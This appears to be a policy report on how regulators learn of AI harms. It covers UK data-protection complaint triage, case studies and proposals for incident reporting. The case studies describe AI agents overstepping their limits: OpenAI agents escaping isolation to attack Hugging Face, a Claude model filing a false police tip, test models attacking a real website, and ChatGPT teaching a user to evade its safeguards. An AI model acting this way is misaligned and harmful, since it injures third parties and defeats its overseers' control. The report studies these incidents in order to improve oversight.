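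The scale also works badly for people who don't yet know what happened to them. Complaints about access to personal data make up most of the ICO's data protection work. Priya wants her data because it might show why the software rejected her. She can't describe a serious harm until she has seen the data, so her complaint will probably be rated low, and the firm may never have to explain itself. Requests like hers are one of the few ways people can find out that what seemed like an ordinary disappointment was a specific harm.

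A case officer who recognises that a complaint involves AI has an extra reason to look further, because "AI and biometrics" is one of the ICO's three priority areas. Priya can improve her chances by mentioning the software, if she knows about it.

### Twelve complaints in a month

The ICO still counts the complaints it doesn't look into. If it receives twelve about one organisation within a month, staff briefly review what they know about that organisation, looking for patterns such as repeated complaints about the same issue. They may then contact the organisation, give it guidance, monitor it, refer it for stronger action, or do nothing. They look again every six months for at least two years. They don't reopen complaints already closed and recorded.

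The ICO set the threshold at twelve complaints in a month in an update on 28 July 2026, according to MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026). Its consultation had suggested six complaints in two months as an example, so the final threshold requires complaints to arrive four times as fast. The consultation also suggested a trigger based on a sudden rise, such as 50% in a month, but the published framework has none. The ICO says it chose twelve from experience and will review the number every quarter.

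What twelve complaints mean depends on how many harmed people ever write to the ICO.

| Share of harmed people who complain to the ICO | People harmed in a month before the count reaches twelve |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12,000 |
| 1% | 1,200 |
| 5% | 240 |
| 20% | 60 |

If 1% of the people harmed complain, as in the chatbot example, 1,200 people have to be harmed in a single month before the number of complaints prompts a review. That threshold is the same whether they received an unwanted email or lost their jobs. Severity matters only in the triage criteria, which allow an official to pick up a single complaint if it describes a serious harm. The threshold therefore matters mostly for low and moderate harms, which the ICO would otherwise record without further action.

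Some respondents to the ICO's consultation worried about organisations that stay just below the threshold of twelve complaints. Many of them would still reach it in some months by chance. Suppose a company harms 1,000 people a month and 1% complain to the ICO, an average of ten complaints. If the complaints arrive independently, the count will reach twelve in about three of every ten months. But if the company harms 500 people a month, the average is five complaints, and the count will reach twelve only about once in 15 years, during which the company would have harmed 90,000 people.

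The threshold is the same for every organisation. A bank with ten million customers could reach twelve complaints in an ordinary month. If a clinic lost control of the appointment records of all its 1,000 patients and 1% of them complained, there would be only ten complaints. According to the ICO's *The proposed ‘threshold approach’*, the regulator is exploring ways to avoid overlooking small organisations. Some respondents suggested giving more weight to serious complaints, which would help with both problems, but the ICO kept a simple count.

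Counting complaints by organisation also works badly for AI. When five insurers rented the same faulty software, each received four complaints about it. If all twenty people wrote to the ICO, each insurer would have only four complaints against it, well below the threshold of twelve, and the supplier might have none. The ICO does share information from complaints between its teams, so staff could still spot the connection, but the threshold wouldn't prompt them to look for it.

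Asking people to complain to the organisation first makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose 20 people discover on the same day that a dating app has exposed their messages. If they all write to the ICO that week, the count reaches twelve at once, because the ICO records every complaint it receives, presumably including those it sends back. If they write to the app first and it takes between one and four months to answer them, about five people a month will go on to the ICO, and the count will never reach twelve. The app can also reduce the count by compensating the people most likely to persist. The ICO tells organisations that handling complaints well can make it less likely to get involved, which encourages them to put things right but can also keep the ICO from noticing a wider problem.

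### "Noise" or a "digital bin"

John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, defended the approach at a privacy conference in 2026. He said investigating every report would mean "reacting to noise instead of making meaningful interventions", according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists ‘we won’t react to noise’*. In a foreword to the consultation results, the Commissioner argued that the ICO had the same finite resources as before and had to put them where the risk of harm was greatest.

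This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but "noise" is an unfair word for most of the complaints. In 2024/25 the ICO took informal action, such as telling an organisation to do more, in a third of the cases it completed, or about 12,000. That is a high rate if most complaints are noise. Some of the remaining cases were premature or concerned conduct that the ICO thought lawful, so the ICO learned little from them.

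Campaigners say the ICO has stopped enforcing the law. In December 2025, 70 civil liberties groups, academics and legal experts asked MPs to investigate a "collapse in enforcement activity". Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* says the regulator took regulatory action in one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. That complaint count is well below the ICO's own totals, and the figure for regulatory action seems to leave out informal action. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) reports nearly 40,000 complaints and two fines in "last year", but its complaint count matches neither of the ICO's latest two annual totals.

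The ICO still imposes fines. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* puts the year's total at £33.8 million, including a £14.47 million penalty against Reddit for unlawfully using children's data. But a few large fines are compatible with the campaigners' main complaint, that ordinary breaches carry no consequences. Suppose Priya's recruitment firm ignores five data requests a month and one of those people writes to the ICO. Each complaint looks low-harm, and the count never gets near twelve, so the firm can go on ignoring requests for years.

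About 15% of the 81 responses to the consultation made a version of this argument. At least one cited behavioural economics research, which it said showed that the certainty of enforcement deters people more than its severity. The ICO replied that focusing on serious cases would strengthen the incentive to comply. That is probably true for organisations that risk causing serious harm, since they now face quicker attention, but the incentive has probably weakened for organisations whose breaches are small and frequent.

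Good Law Project, which brings public interest cases, says the ICO will put complaints of low or moderate harm in a "digital bin". This overstates the policy, because the ICO can still examine a low-harm complaint based on other criteria, for example if it affects many people. How often this happens is unknown. Mishcon de Reya says the ICO's impact assessment gave no estimate of how many complaints it would only record, and has asked for one in a letter. In its consultation response, the Open Rights Group also objects to the ICO using its own strategic priorities as a criterion, since a harm can be serious without being a priority.

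The two sides also disagree about whether merely recording a complaint is legal. In 2023 the Court of Appeal decided a case brought by Ben Delo, whose complaint the ICO had closed without a full investigation. According to the ICO (2023), the court confirmed that the ICO has broad discretion over how far to investigate and need not decide whether anyone broke the law. Mishcon de Reya accepts this, but argues that the ICO must investigate enough to form a view on whether a breach is likely, and that only sorting a complaint by harm doesn't meet this requirement. The ICO replied that its initial screening counts as an investigation.

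The letter makes a good point about complaints that the ICO records without forming a view. But the court also accepted that the ICO may stop handling an individual complaint and use it in a wider inquiry, which is roughly the purpose of the threshold. The letter relies heavily on Article 77 and part of Article 57 of the British GDPR, both of which the 2025 Act has since deleted. The ICO must still investigate "to the extent appropriate", so the dispute over what that means remains, but the campaigners would now have to argue from different wording.

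The legal question matters less for early warning than whether anyone learns from the recorded complaints. An official who reads 300 recorded complaints about one app together could learn more than one who investigates three of them separately, but that would depend on how well the complaints describe what happened. People who answered the consultation were concerned that complaints the ICO hadn't investigated would give it incomplete information.

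### The first months

The last published quarter ended on 31 March 2026, about seven weeks after the framework appeared. By then the number of open cases had fallen from its December peak, which the ICO called early progress. The share of complaints answered within six months rose from 52.0% to 67.6%, while the share answered within 90 days fell from 30.6% to 23.2%. Clearing cases that had waited three to six months would produce that pattern, so these figures are weak evidence about triage.

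The ICO expected a significant improvement from April and may well have achieved it, but the share of complaints answered within 90 days is a poor test of the new system. If an official reads a complaint, records it and writes to the complainant the same day, it presumably counts as answered within 90 days. The ICO could therefore meet its 80% target by just recording nearly every complaint, and the figure would not show how many serious ones it had missed.

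The threshold has been in place for only about four months, and the ICO doesn't appear to have published how many organisations have reached it or what happened to them. It has said it won't list the organisations that reach the threshold, but it publishes the number of complaints about each organisation.

So far, the British figures support a modest version of the firm-first argument. A regulator that owes every complainant an answer can fall far behind, and serious complaints then wait with the rest. But the ICO's performance fell most steeply before the surge, because of a year of unfilled jobs and a small rise in complaints. The ICO also had no system then for putting serious cases first. It is too early to say whether triage has fixed this. The most useful check would be for someone outside the ICO to read a random sample of the complaints it only recorded and count how many described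 a serious harm.

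## AI harms that nobody is placed to complain about

A regulator can learn from complaints only about harms that somebody has noticed, however quickly it reads them. Supporters of self-reporting argue that nobody outside the company is in a position to notice many AI harms, including some of the worst. If they are right, better complaint forms and shorter deadlines can do little to help regulators learn about those harms.

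Nobody has measured how often people outside a company can notice the harm its AI does. But some kinds of harm are clearly easier to notice than others, and the public record shows how several well-known cases were discovered.

### Who could notice

| Who could notice | Example | What stands in the way of a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A user who knows about the harm | Mara, once her friend shows her the post | Delay, effort and doubt that complaining will help |
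| A person judged by a system they never see | Priya, whom a recruitment firm's software rejects | The rejection looks ordinary |
| A third party who isn't a customer | Tomas, whose clinic's website an AI agent breaks into | He may not know which company to blame |
| A crowd of people, each slightly harmed | Savers who each lose £10 a year to an app's bad advice | Each loss is too small to see or to pursue |
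| Nobody yet | An agent that leaves its test environment and does nothing else | There is no victim |

Deadlines, signposting and effort matter most for users like Mara, but the person harmed may be the last to notice the harm. A child who hides conversations with a chatbot is unlikely to complain about them, so a parent or friend often has to notice the problem.

Priya knows that the recruitment firm turned her down, but not whether its software made a mistake. Occasionally an applicant can find out with a test. According to a lawsuit that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought in 2022, an applicant rejected by iTutorGroup's software got an interview after reapplying with the same details except for a later date of birth. The test worked only because the form asked for a date of birth. Changing one answer would have revealed nothing if the software had scored recordings of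 applicants' voices.

The law could help by requiring the firm to tell Priya that software had assessed her, as EU law requires platforms to tell users when a filter has removed their post. She would then know what to ask about, though not whether the assessment was wrong.

Tomas can see that somebody broke into the clinic's website, but not whether it was a criminal, a bored teenager or an AI agent in a developer's test. Asking him to complain to the developer first makes little sense when identifying the developer is the hardest step. Article 85 of the AI Act suits him better because it doesn't require complainants to be customers.

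Small harms to many people are even harder to detect through complaints. Suppose a budgeting app recommends savings accounts to two million users, and a fault makes it favour accounts that pay 0.2 percentage points less than the best ones. A user with £5,000 in savings loses £10 a year. If every user has that much, they lose £20 million a year in total. Few would notice, and fewer would complain over £10. But an official who put 200 test questions to the app and compared its answers with published interest rates could probably find the fault in a day.

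Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies may be unable to detect some harms, especially those with diffuse effects, and that finding these depends entirely on reports from the people affected. This is true of some harms. If an app gives slightly wrong tax advice, the company sees only a polite conversation, and the user may not learn of the error until a tax bill arrives a year later. In the savings example, the company is much better placed than users to detect the harm, because it has all the recommendations and each user has only one. The risk there is that nobody looks, because the company has no reason to check and users have no other recommendations to compare with their own.

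When a model deceives the people testing it, or an agent escapes without doing damage, the only witnesses usually work for the developer or for a firm it has hired. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

These differences limit what complaints can do. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the people whom AI seriously harms in a year could notice the harm and identify the company. If one in a hundred of them now reaches a regulator, the regulator hears from 0.4% of everyone harmed. Perfect complaint rules could raise that a hundredfold, to 40%, but the other 60% would still not complain. Much better complaint rules could therefore be worth having even if complaints never reveal most AI harm. One complaint can also uncover harm to people who never noticed it, as the iTutorGroup applicant's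 test did, so the 40% understates what a good investigator could learn.

### How five cases reached an authority

| Case | Who noticed first | How an authority learned of it | Delay | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' suicides after chatbot use | Their parents, after the deaths | The parents sued | Eight months in one case, four in another | Courts took up the claims, and a federal agency questioned seven companies |
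| Sexualised images made with Grok | The women pictured and other users of X | Press reports and public protest | Under three weeks to a formal investigation | Britain and the EU opened investigations |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI notified EU authorities | Days before OpenAI recognised its own agents | California sued OpenAI |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | Anthropic told the police | 81 days | The police criticised the delay |
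| The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account | OpenAI's automated system | OpenAI told the police after the shooting | More than seven months | British Columbia sued OpenAI |

As far as public accounts show, no harmed person brought any of these cases to an authority by complaining to the company and then taking the complaint to a higher tier.

The first row covers two lawsuits. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind the Character.AI companion chatbots in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to the lawsuit, his parents had seen him withdraw and taken him to a therapist, but they didn't understand what part the chatbot played. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old in California found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after he died in April 2025, and they sued that August. OpenAI denies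 that it caused his death.

Both families knew of their loss, but could blame a chatbot only after reading the conversations. A family that couldn't unlock the phone might never have made the connection. Suing also takes money or a lawyer who doesn't need payment in advance, so probably only a small part of this kind of harm reaches the courts. Lawsuits can still prompt other authorities to act. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. The lawsuits and their press coverage may have contributed to that order, though the agency had other reasons to look.

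The *Raine* lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content. If that is right, the company's software had detected the danger months before his parents knew of it, and the information was not passed on.

Regulators responded fastest in the Grok case. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network, asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The European Commission followed on 26 January. Women did complain to X, but the regulators didn't need those complaints, because Grok had posted many of the images publicly under the women's own posts. An app that made the same images privately would do much the same harm, but most of the women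 would never know about it, so the speed of the Grok response is a poor guide to how quickly regulators would learn of such an app.

Unlike Tomas's clinic, Hugging Face is a technology company, and it could tell that somebody was inside its systems, although it couldn't at first tell who. METR, which investigated the break-in, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were in contact with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. An authority would have needed to hear from both companies, because Hugging Face had the evidence of the attack and OpenAI had the records that identified the attackers.

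California did not learn of the break-in through its reporting law, because officials decided that it fell below the law's threshold. The state sued OpenAI anyway in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

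### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form as though it might know something about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

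The police had the tip in their records from 18 July but didn't know that it mattered. The site had marked it as spam and never passed it on to them. The spam filter kept detectives from following a false lead, but it also hid the only evidence the police had. A detective who read the tip would have thought it came from a crank or a mistaken member of the public. A third party who receives something false from an AI system may have no way to tell that a machine wrote it.

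The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, but nearly nine-tenths of it came before Anthropic knew. A law requiring companies to report within 15 days of discovery would not have helped, because Anthropic took nine. Shortening the first 72 days would have required better monitoring, or a rule that companies check what their agents have done within a set time.

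The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an earlier search for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Only Anthropic could have searched the 481 million transcripts. It found four cases and says that it notified everyone affected.

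In October 2026 Anthropic reported several more kinds of unintended action, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal. That may well be true, but Anthropic chose what to count and withheld the names of the organisations. It had decent reasons for withholding them, since some organisations had asked it to and naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It also notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The Philadelphia police judged the same event more harshly than Anthropic did, though they agreed that their own safeguards had limited the damage. They were able to judge it only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

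### A danger that OpenAI saw in advance

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. The reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", so the company did not do so. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting.

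Unlike the delay in Philadelphia, the delay of seven months or more here came almost entirely after the company had noticed, so better monitoring would have made no difference. Nobody else could have raised the alarm in June 2025. The future victims didn't know they were in danger, and the user had no reason to complain about anything except the ban. Since the account had not yet led to any harm, it also fell outside every reporting duty that now applies to AI incidents in the EU or California.

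OpenAI told reporters that it set a high bar for referring users to the police because it wanted to protect their privacy and avoid the distress that overly broad referrals can cause, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack*. As an invented example, suppose a company's system flags 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users later attack someone. If the company reports all 20,000, the police have to look into 2,000 people for each attacker. If it reports only the 200 who seem about to act, and these include four of the ten, the police look into 50 people for each attacker and miss the other six. Neither rule is obviously right, and people who are struggling might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it would call the police.

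Requiring the danger to be imminent is harder to defend. An attack more than seven months away would hardly ever meet that test, so the rule tends to exclude the earliest warnings, which leave the most time to help. OpenAI has since changed its position, and an executive said it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The shooter's second account also shows that closing one account doesn't stop a person from using the service.

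Some OpenAI employees seem to have disagreed at the time. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The June decision may have looked more reasonable then than it does in hindsight, since many people write violent things to chatbots and hurt nobody. A bank customer who disagrees with the bank can go to an ombudsman, but an employee who disagreed with this decision would probably have had to give a user's private conversations to the police without the company's permission.

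The authorities have also had trouble finding out afterwards what happened. The province's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). An American journalist then published some of the conversations and found that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, which told the public more on that point than OpenAI had. The federal government said the journalist's report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

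### People and automated monitors

In the last two cases, the company noticed before anyone outside it did, but that doesn't show whether companies usually do. People reported 38.3% of cloud service incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues treat as a sign of systemic gaps in monitoring.

The original study is narrower than that suggests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which sells access to OpenAI's models, with the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

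| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported first | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

Removing the false alarms raises people's share of the AI incidents slightly, to about 39%. The comparison with the company's other services is the most informative, because the record-keeping was the same and the company relied on people almost three times as often for AI. This was partly because the AI services were new. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other products. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024.

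The "people" in the study include both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, and the published figures don't separate them, so an engineer who spots an odd graph counts the same as a hospital reporting that the service is producing nonsense.

The incidents are also mostly technical faults. Among the severe ones, about half were slow or failing services, and another 36% were failures to set up a model or other resources. Only 14.5% involved bad output, and 3.8% of all the severe incidents involved a faulty content filter, the type of fault closest to harming a person. Many of the customers were businesses, which are more likely than Mara to know that something is wrong and whom to call. The records contain only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed, so the study can't show how many went unnoticed.

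In one example from the study, a monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of a service's requests failed within an hour. Monitors of this type would miss the harm to Mara because when the companion chatbot pleads with her to stay, it replies quickly and fluently, and no request fails.

Automated systems that scan conversations work better when their designers know what to look for. OpenAI's software flagged violent content in the Tumbler Ridge account and, if the allegations in the *Raine* lawsuit are true, hundreds of messages about self-harm. In Microsoft's records, users often reported bad answers that the monitors had missed. This evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that automated systems are good at finding expected dangers and people are better at noticing unexpected ones. If so, an authority that relied only on companies' monitors would be slowest to learn about new kinds of harm,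 which it most needs to hear about early.

### Why these cases are not a sample

All five cases became famous because people died, well-known companies were involved, or the images were on public display, which has little to do with how common such cases are. They show that each route to an authority exists, but not how often it works. Nor do they show that parents usually discover chatbot harms, or that complaint systems never do. If a company receives ten complaints about a feature and quietly removes it, the complaints have worked, but no newspaper reports it.

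Companies' own disclosures have a similar bias. Anthropic appears in the table because it searched its records, told the police and published an account. A developer that never searched its records would have no false tips to disclose, and might therefore seem safer.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well publicised cases track a fuller record. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its roads to report each collision within ten days. They compared 85 months of these reports with entries in the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press. The state recorded between one and 22 collisions every month, while the database never recorded more than four in a month and had none in 54% of the months.

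The two counts had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in step and 0 that they were unrelated. Shifting one of them by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, didn't produce a reliable link either. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which also includes crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Most collisions are also presumably too minor for newspapers to cover. But anyone who used the press record to judge whether self-driving cars were causing more collisions would have learned almost nothing.

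The state's reports on self-driving cars show how much the press leaves out. They also come with the number of miles driven, so an official can tell whether collisions are rising because the cars are getting worse or because there are more of them. No comparable record exists for companion chatbots, hiring software or AI agents. The false tip in Philadelphia could be one of a handful of such events or one of thousands that no company has looked for.

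## Designing an incident pipeline for advanced AI

Authorities can't rely on lawsuits, press reports and companies' voluntary disclosures to learn about AI harms. Several groups have proposed permanent reporting systems instead. The groups mostly agree that authorities need more reports, but they differ over who should have to report and what should happen to companies that report.

### The main proposals

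*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations would be encouraged to report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report too. Reports would go to a body independent of the company and follow a standard format in every sector. A separate agency would investigate the worst incidents.

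Their most striking evidence for compulsory reporting comes from the American road safety regulator, which investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, and it then recorded 522 in less than two years. The comparison exaggerates the order's effect, because recording a crash takes much less work than investigating one, the later figure covers more types of system, and more of these cars were on the road. Still, the order probably explains a good part of the increase.

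The governor of California commissioned a second proposal, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It also combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and would start with a short list of harms that officials could extend as they learn. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same, but three of its four authors also worked on the California report, so the two aren't independent support for the idea.

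| Proposal | Who must report | Who else may report | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | Companies, for incidents the rules cover | Other organisations and the public | A separate agency investigates the worst incidents |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers | Users | Officials start with a short list of harms and extend it |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Developers, for narrowly defined grave events | Anyone, for lesser harms | Reports go through existing systems where possible |
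| Robusto | Nobody | Anyone who volunteers | Congress sets up a national hub |

The last row comes from *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo by Robusto (2025) for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A voluntary hub is cheaper for companies and probably easier to get through Congress. But Dixon and Frase found that American healthcare, which relied on voluntary reports, missed incidents and collected data that nobody could compare.

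These proposals mostly concern events that harmed someone or nearly did, but outside researchers often find flaws before any such event. Suppose Ines, who tests chatbots at a university, discovers that a certain phrase makes a companion chatbot coach users in fasting. No user has typed the phrase yet, so she has no incident to report. The terms of service may also forbid her testing, and the developer could close her account or threaten to sue.

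Bommasani and colleagues describe a proposed "safe harbour" to protect good-faith research like Ines's. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates called for one in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues also want a way to pass findings to everyone affected, because a phrase that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on other developers' models. The safe harbour could also protect someone who publishes the phrase before anyone can fix the flaw, so protection should depend on giving developers notice first. Ines would probably need a separate channel from Mara's, since a form for harmed people would require her to say who was hurt.

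### What aviation adds

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine American industries. They found that a system can aim to learn from accidents or to hold companies responsible, but seldom manages both, because people are reluctant to report to someone who may fine them.

The best-known system built for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report unsafe events, including their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, chose NASA to run it because NASA has no power over them. NASA removes details that identify the reporter. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and revealed hazards that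 no other source had.

The American railway regulator copied this design, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A promise of confidentiality is therefore not enough to make companies take part.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely, share little and have almost no trade unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. Bommasani and colleagues observe that reporting systems tend to work better when the reporter also wants the risk gone. Pilots do, because they are on the plane, but an engineer whose bonus depends on longer conversations has no such interest in reporting the pleading feature. The aviation model would work much better for incidents in which an agent slips out of its test environment, because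 these embarrass the developer and earn it nothing.

Such a system would also collect near misses, which the harm-based laws mostly ignore. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is similar, a system that accepts only reports of major harm would miss most of the evidence about how accidents start.

Evidence also supports reporting that can lead to penalties. According to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the companies became more careful. A country could therefore use both methods, requiring companies to report grave harms to a regulator that can fine them and letting their staff report near misses in confidence to a body that can't. The country would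 have to fund a second organisation, and the regulator might not learn who was involved in the near misses.

An investigator separate from both companies and regulators would also help. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, borrows from aviation the idea that one body should operate, another regulate and a third investigate. It argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that make it look bad.

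### What drug safety adds

Drug safety offers a model for reports from the public. American drug manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious side effects, while doctors and patients may write to the agency directly without contacting the manufacturer first.

It is hard to say how much patients' own reports add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, who must report, file 90% of the reports in one of the FDA's main databases, which suggests that mandatory reporting supplies most of the volume. But many of those reports may have started with a patient or doctor who told the manufacturer, and the other 10% could include problems that manufacturers overlooked or explained away. Wei and Heim also write that letting the public report to regulators has improved product safety, but they give no figure.

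The clearer lesson is that someone has to follow up on the reports. In 1998, academic researchers set up a project called RADAR to investigate individual cases of suspected drug reactions. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with finding dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and the ordinary reporting system had missed. RADAR's findings led to new warnings on drug labels, and it found problems sooner than the FDA did alone.

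Mandatory reporting has limits here too. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that many vaccine reactions go unreported even where the law requires reporting them. A stricter law wouldn't help when a doctor doesn't suspect that the vaccine caused the reaction.

### Four designs for the chatbot

A regulator could require people to exhaust the company's complaint process before it will hear a complaint, accept complaints directly, or leave complaints with the company and require the company to report what it learns.

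Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 people harmed by Mara's chatbot in March were hospitalised. Half of the 20 realise that the chatbot played a part, and a fifth of those complain to the company, so two of its 1,000 complaints are grave. If a tenth of complainants go on to the regulator after the company answers, the regulator receives an average of 0.2 grave complaints a month, or about one every five months if harm continues at this rate.

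Take four designs:

- **Exhaustion rule.** The company has eight weeks to answer first.
- **Direct access.** Of the people who notice the harm, 5% write to the regulator, which is a quarter of the share who complain to the company.
- **Monthly complaints returns.** The company reports how many complaints it received, with a separate count of those that mention hospital treatment. It files within ten days of the end of the month.
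- **A duty to forward grave cases.** The company sends each grave complaint to the regulator within three days. It recognises four in five of them.

To compare their speed, take a user who is ready to complain on 5 May.

| Design | What the regulator receives | Grave cases, on average | Chance of at least one | When it hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion rule | 100 complaints | 0.2 | 18% | 30 June |
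| Direct access | 250 complaints | 0.5 | 40% | 5 May |
| Monthly returns | A count of 1,000 complaints | 2 | 88% | 10 June |
| Duty to forward | One or two case reports | 1.6 | 81% | 8 May |

The returns reveal slightly more grave cases than the duty to forward, but they arrive a month later and contain only a number. An official who sees a "2" in the hospital column has to ask the company what happened. Without that column, the official could not tell that the 1,000 included those two cases.

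The result for the exhaustion rule depends heavily on how many of the worst-hit people persist. The chance of hearing from at least one would rise from 18% to 64% if half of them did, and fall to 4% if only one in fifty did. The returns and the duty to forward don't depend on persistence, which is a large advantage when nobody knows the true rate.

The duty to forward depends on the company instead. In this example, it reveals more grave cases than direct access if the company forwards more than a quarter of the grave complaints it receives. If the company forwards none, the regulator learns nothing from it, but direct access still gives the regulator a 40% chance of learning about a grave case. Using both raises the chance to about 88%, if writing to the regulator doesn't change how likely people are to complain to the company. Direct access is therefore valuable mainly as insurance against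 a careless or dishonest company.

The example assumes that few people write to a regulator unprompted. If everyone who complains instead used a single form that went to both the company and the regulator, as in the American financial complaint system, the regulator would receive an average of two grave cases on the first day. The drawback is that it would also receive the other 998 complaints.

### Who else should be able to report

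Under all four designs, at least 18 of the 20 grave cases go unreported on average, because most of the people harmed never complain. Improving the earlier steps could matter more than the choice of design. If emergency doctors started asking patients in crisis about chatbots, and recognised and reported five of the 20 cases, that would be more than twice as many as are reported under any of the four designs.

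Such a network can be broad. Pesticides harm farm workers who use them and shoppers who never see them, so the American system for pesticide incidents draws on poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments, according to Wei and Heim. For chatbots, the equivalents might be crisis helplines, school counsellors and parents. But outsiders can mistake the cause of a harm. A doctor may learn that a patient talked to a chatbot every night but be unable to tell whether this made the illness worse or was a symptom of it.

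The company can also find cases through its own systems. If software flags dangerous messages from ten of the 20, a duty to forward every grave case the company detects would reveal ten cases, while a duty to forward only complaints would reveal at most two. But the broader duty would also give the state private conversations from people who never asked for help. To limit the intrusion, the company could report the number of cases and what the chatbot did, but withhold names and messages unless an investigator had legal authority to demand them.

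A duty on companies also works only if a company is responsible for the system. If someone runs a companion chatbot at home on a model with freely downloadable weights, there may be no operator to receive or forward complaints. Abraham and colleagues found a similar contrast between self-driving cars and deepfakes. Uber suspended its tests at once after a fatal crash in 2018, but no company could recall deepfake software that thousands of anonymous people had copied. For such systems, an authority may get reports only from the public and from researchers like Ines.

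### Why counting complaints misses rare grave harm

Some regulators look for a wider problem only after a certain number of complaints. For the British data protection regulator, the threshold is twelve in a month. Suppose a different fault also put 20 people a month in hospital and harmed nobody else. Half of them notice, so even if all of those complained immediately, the regulator would receive ten complaints a month, which is below the threshold. At the 5% complaint rate, it would receive one every two months. For grave harm, a single credible report has to be enough to make an official look for a wider problem.

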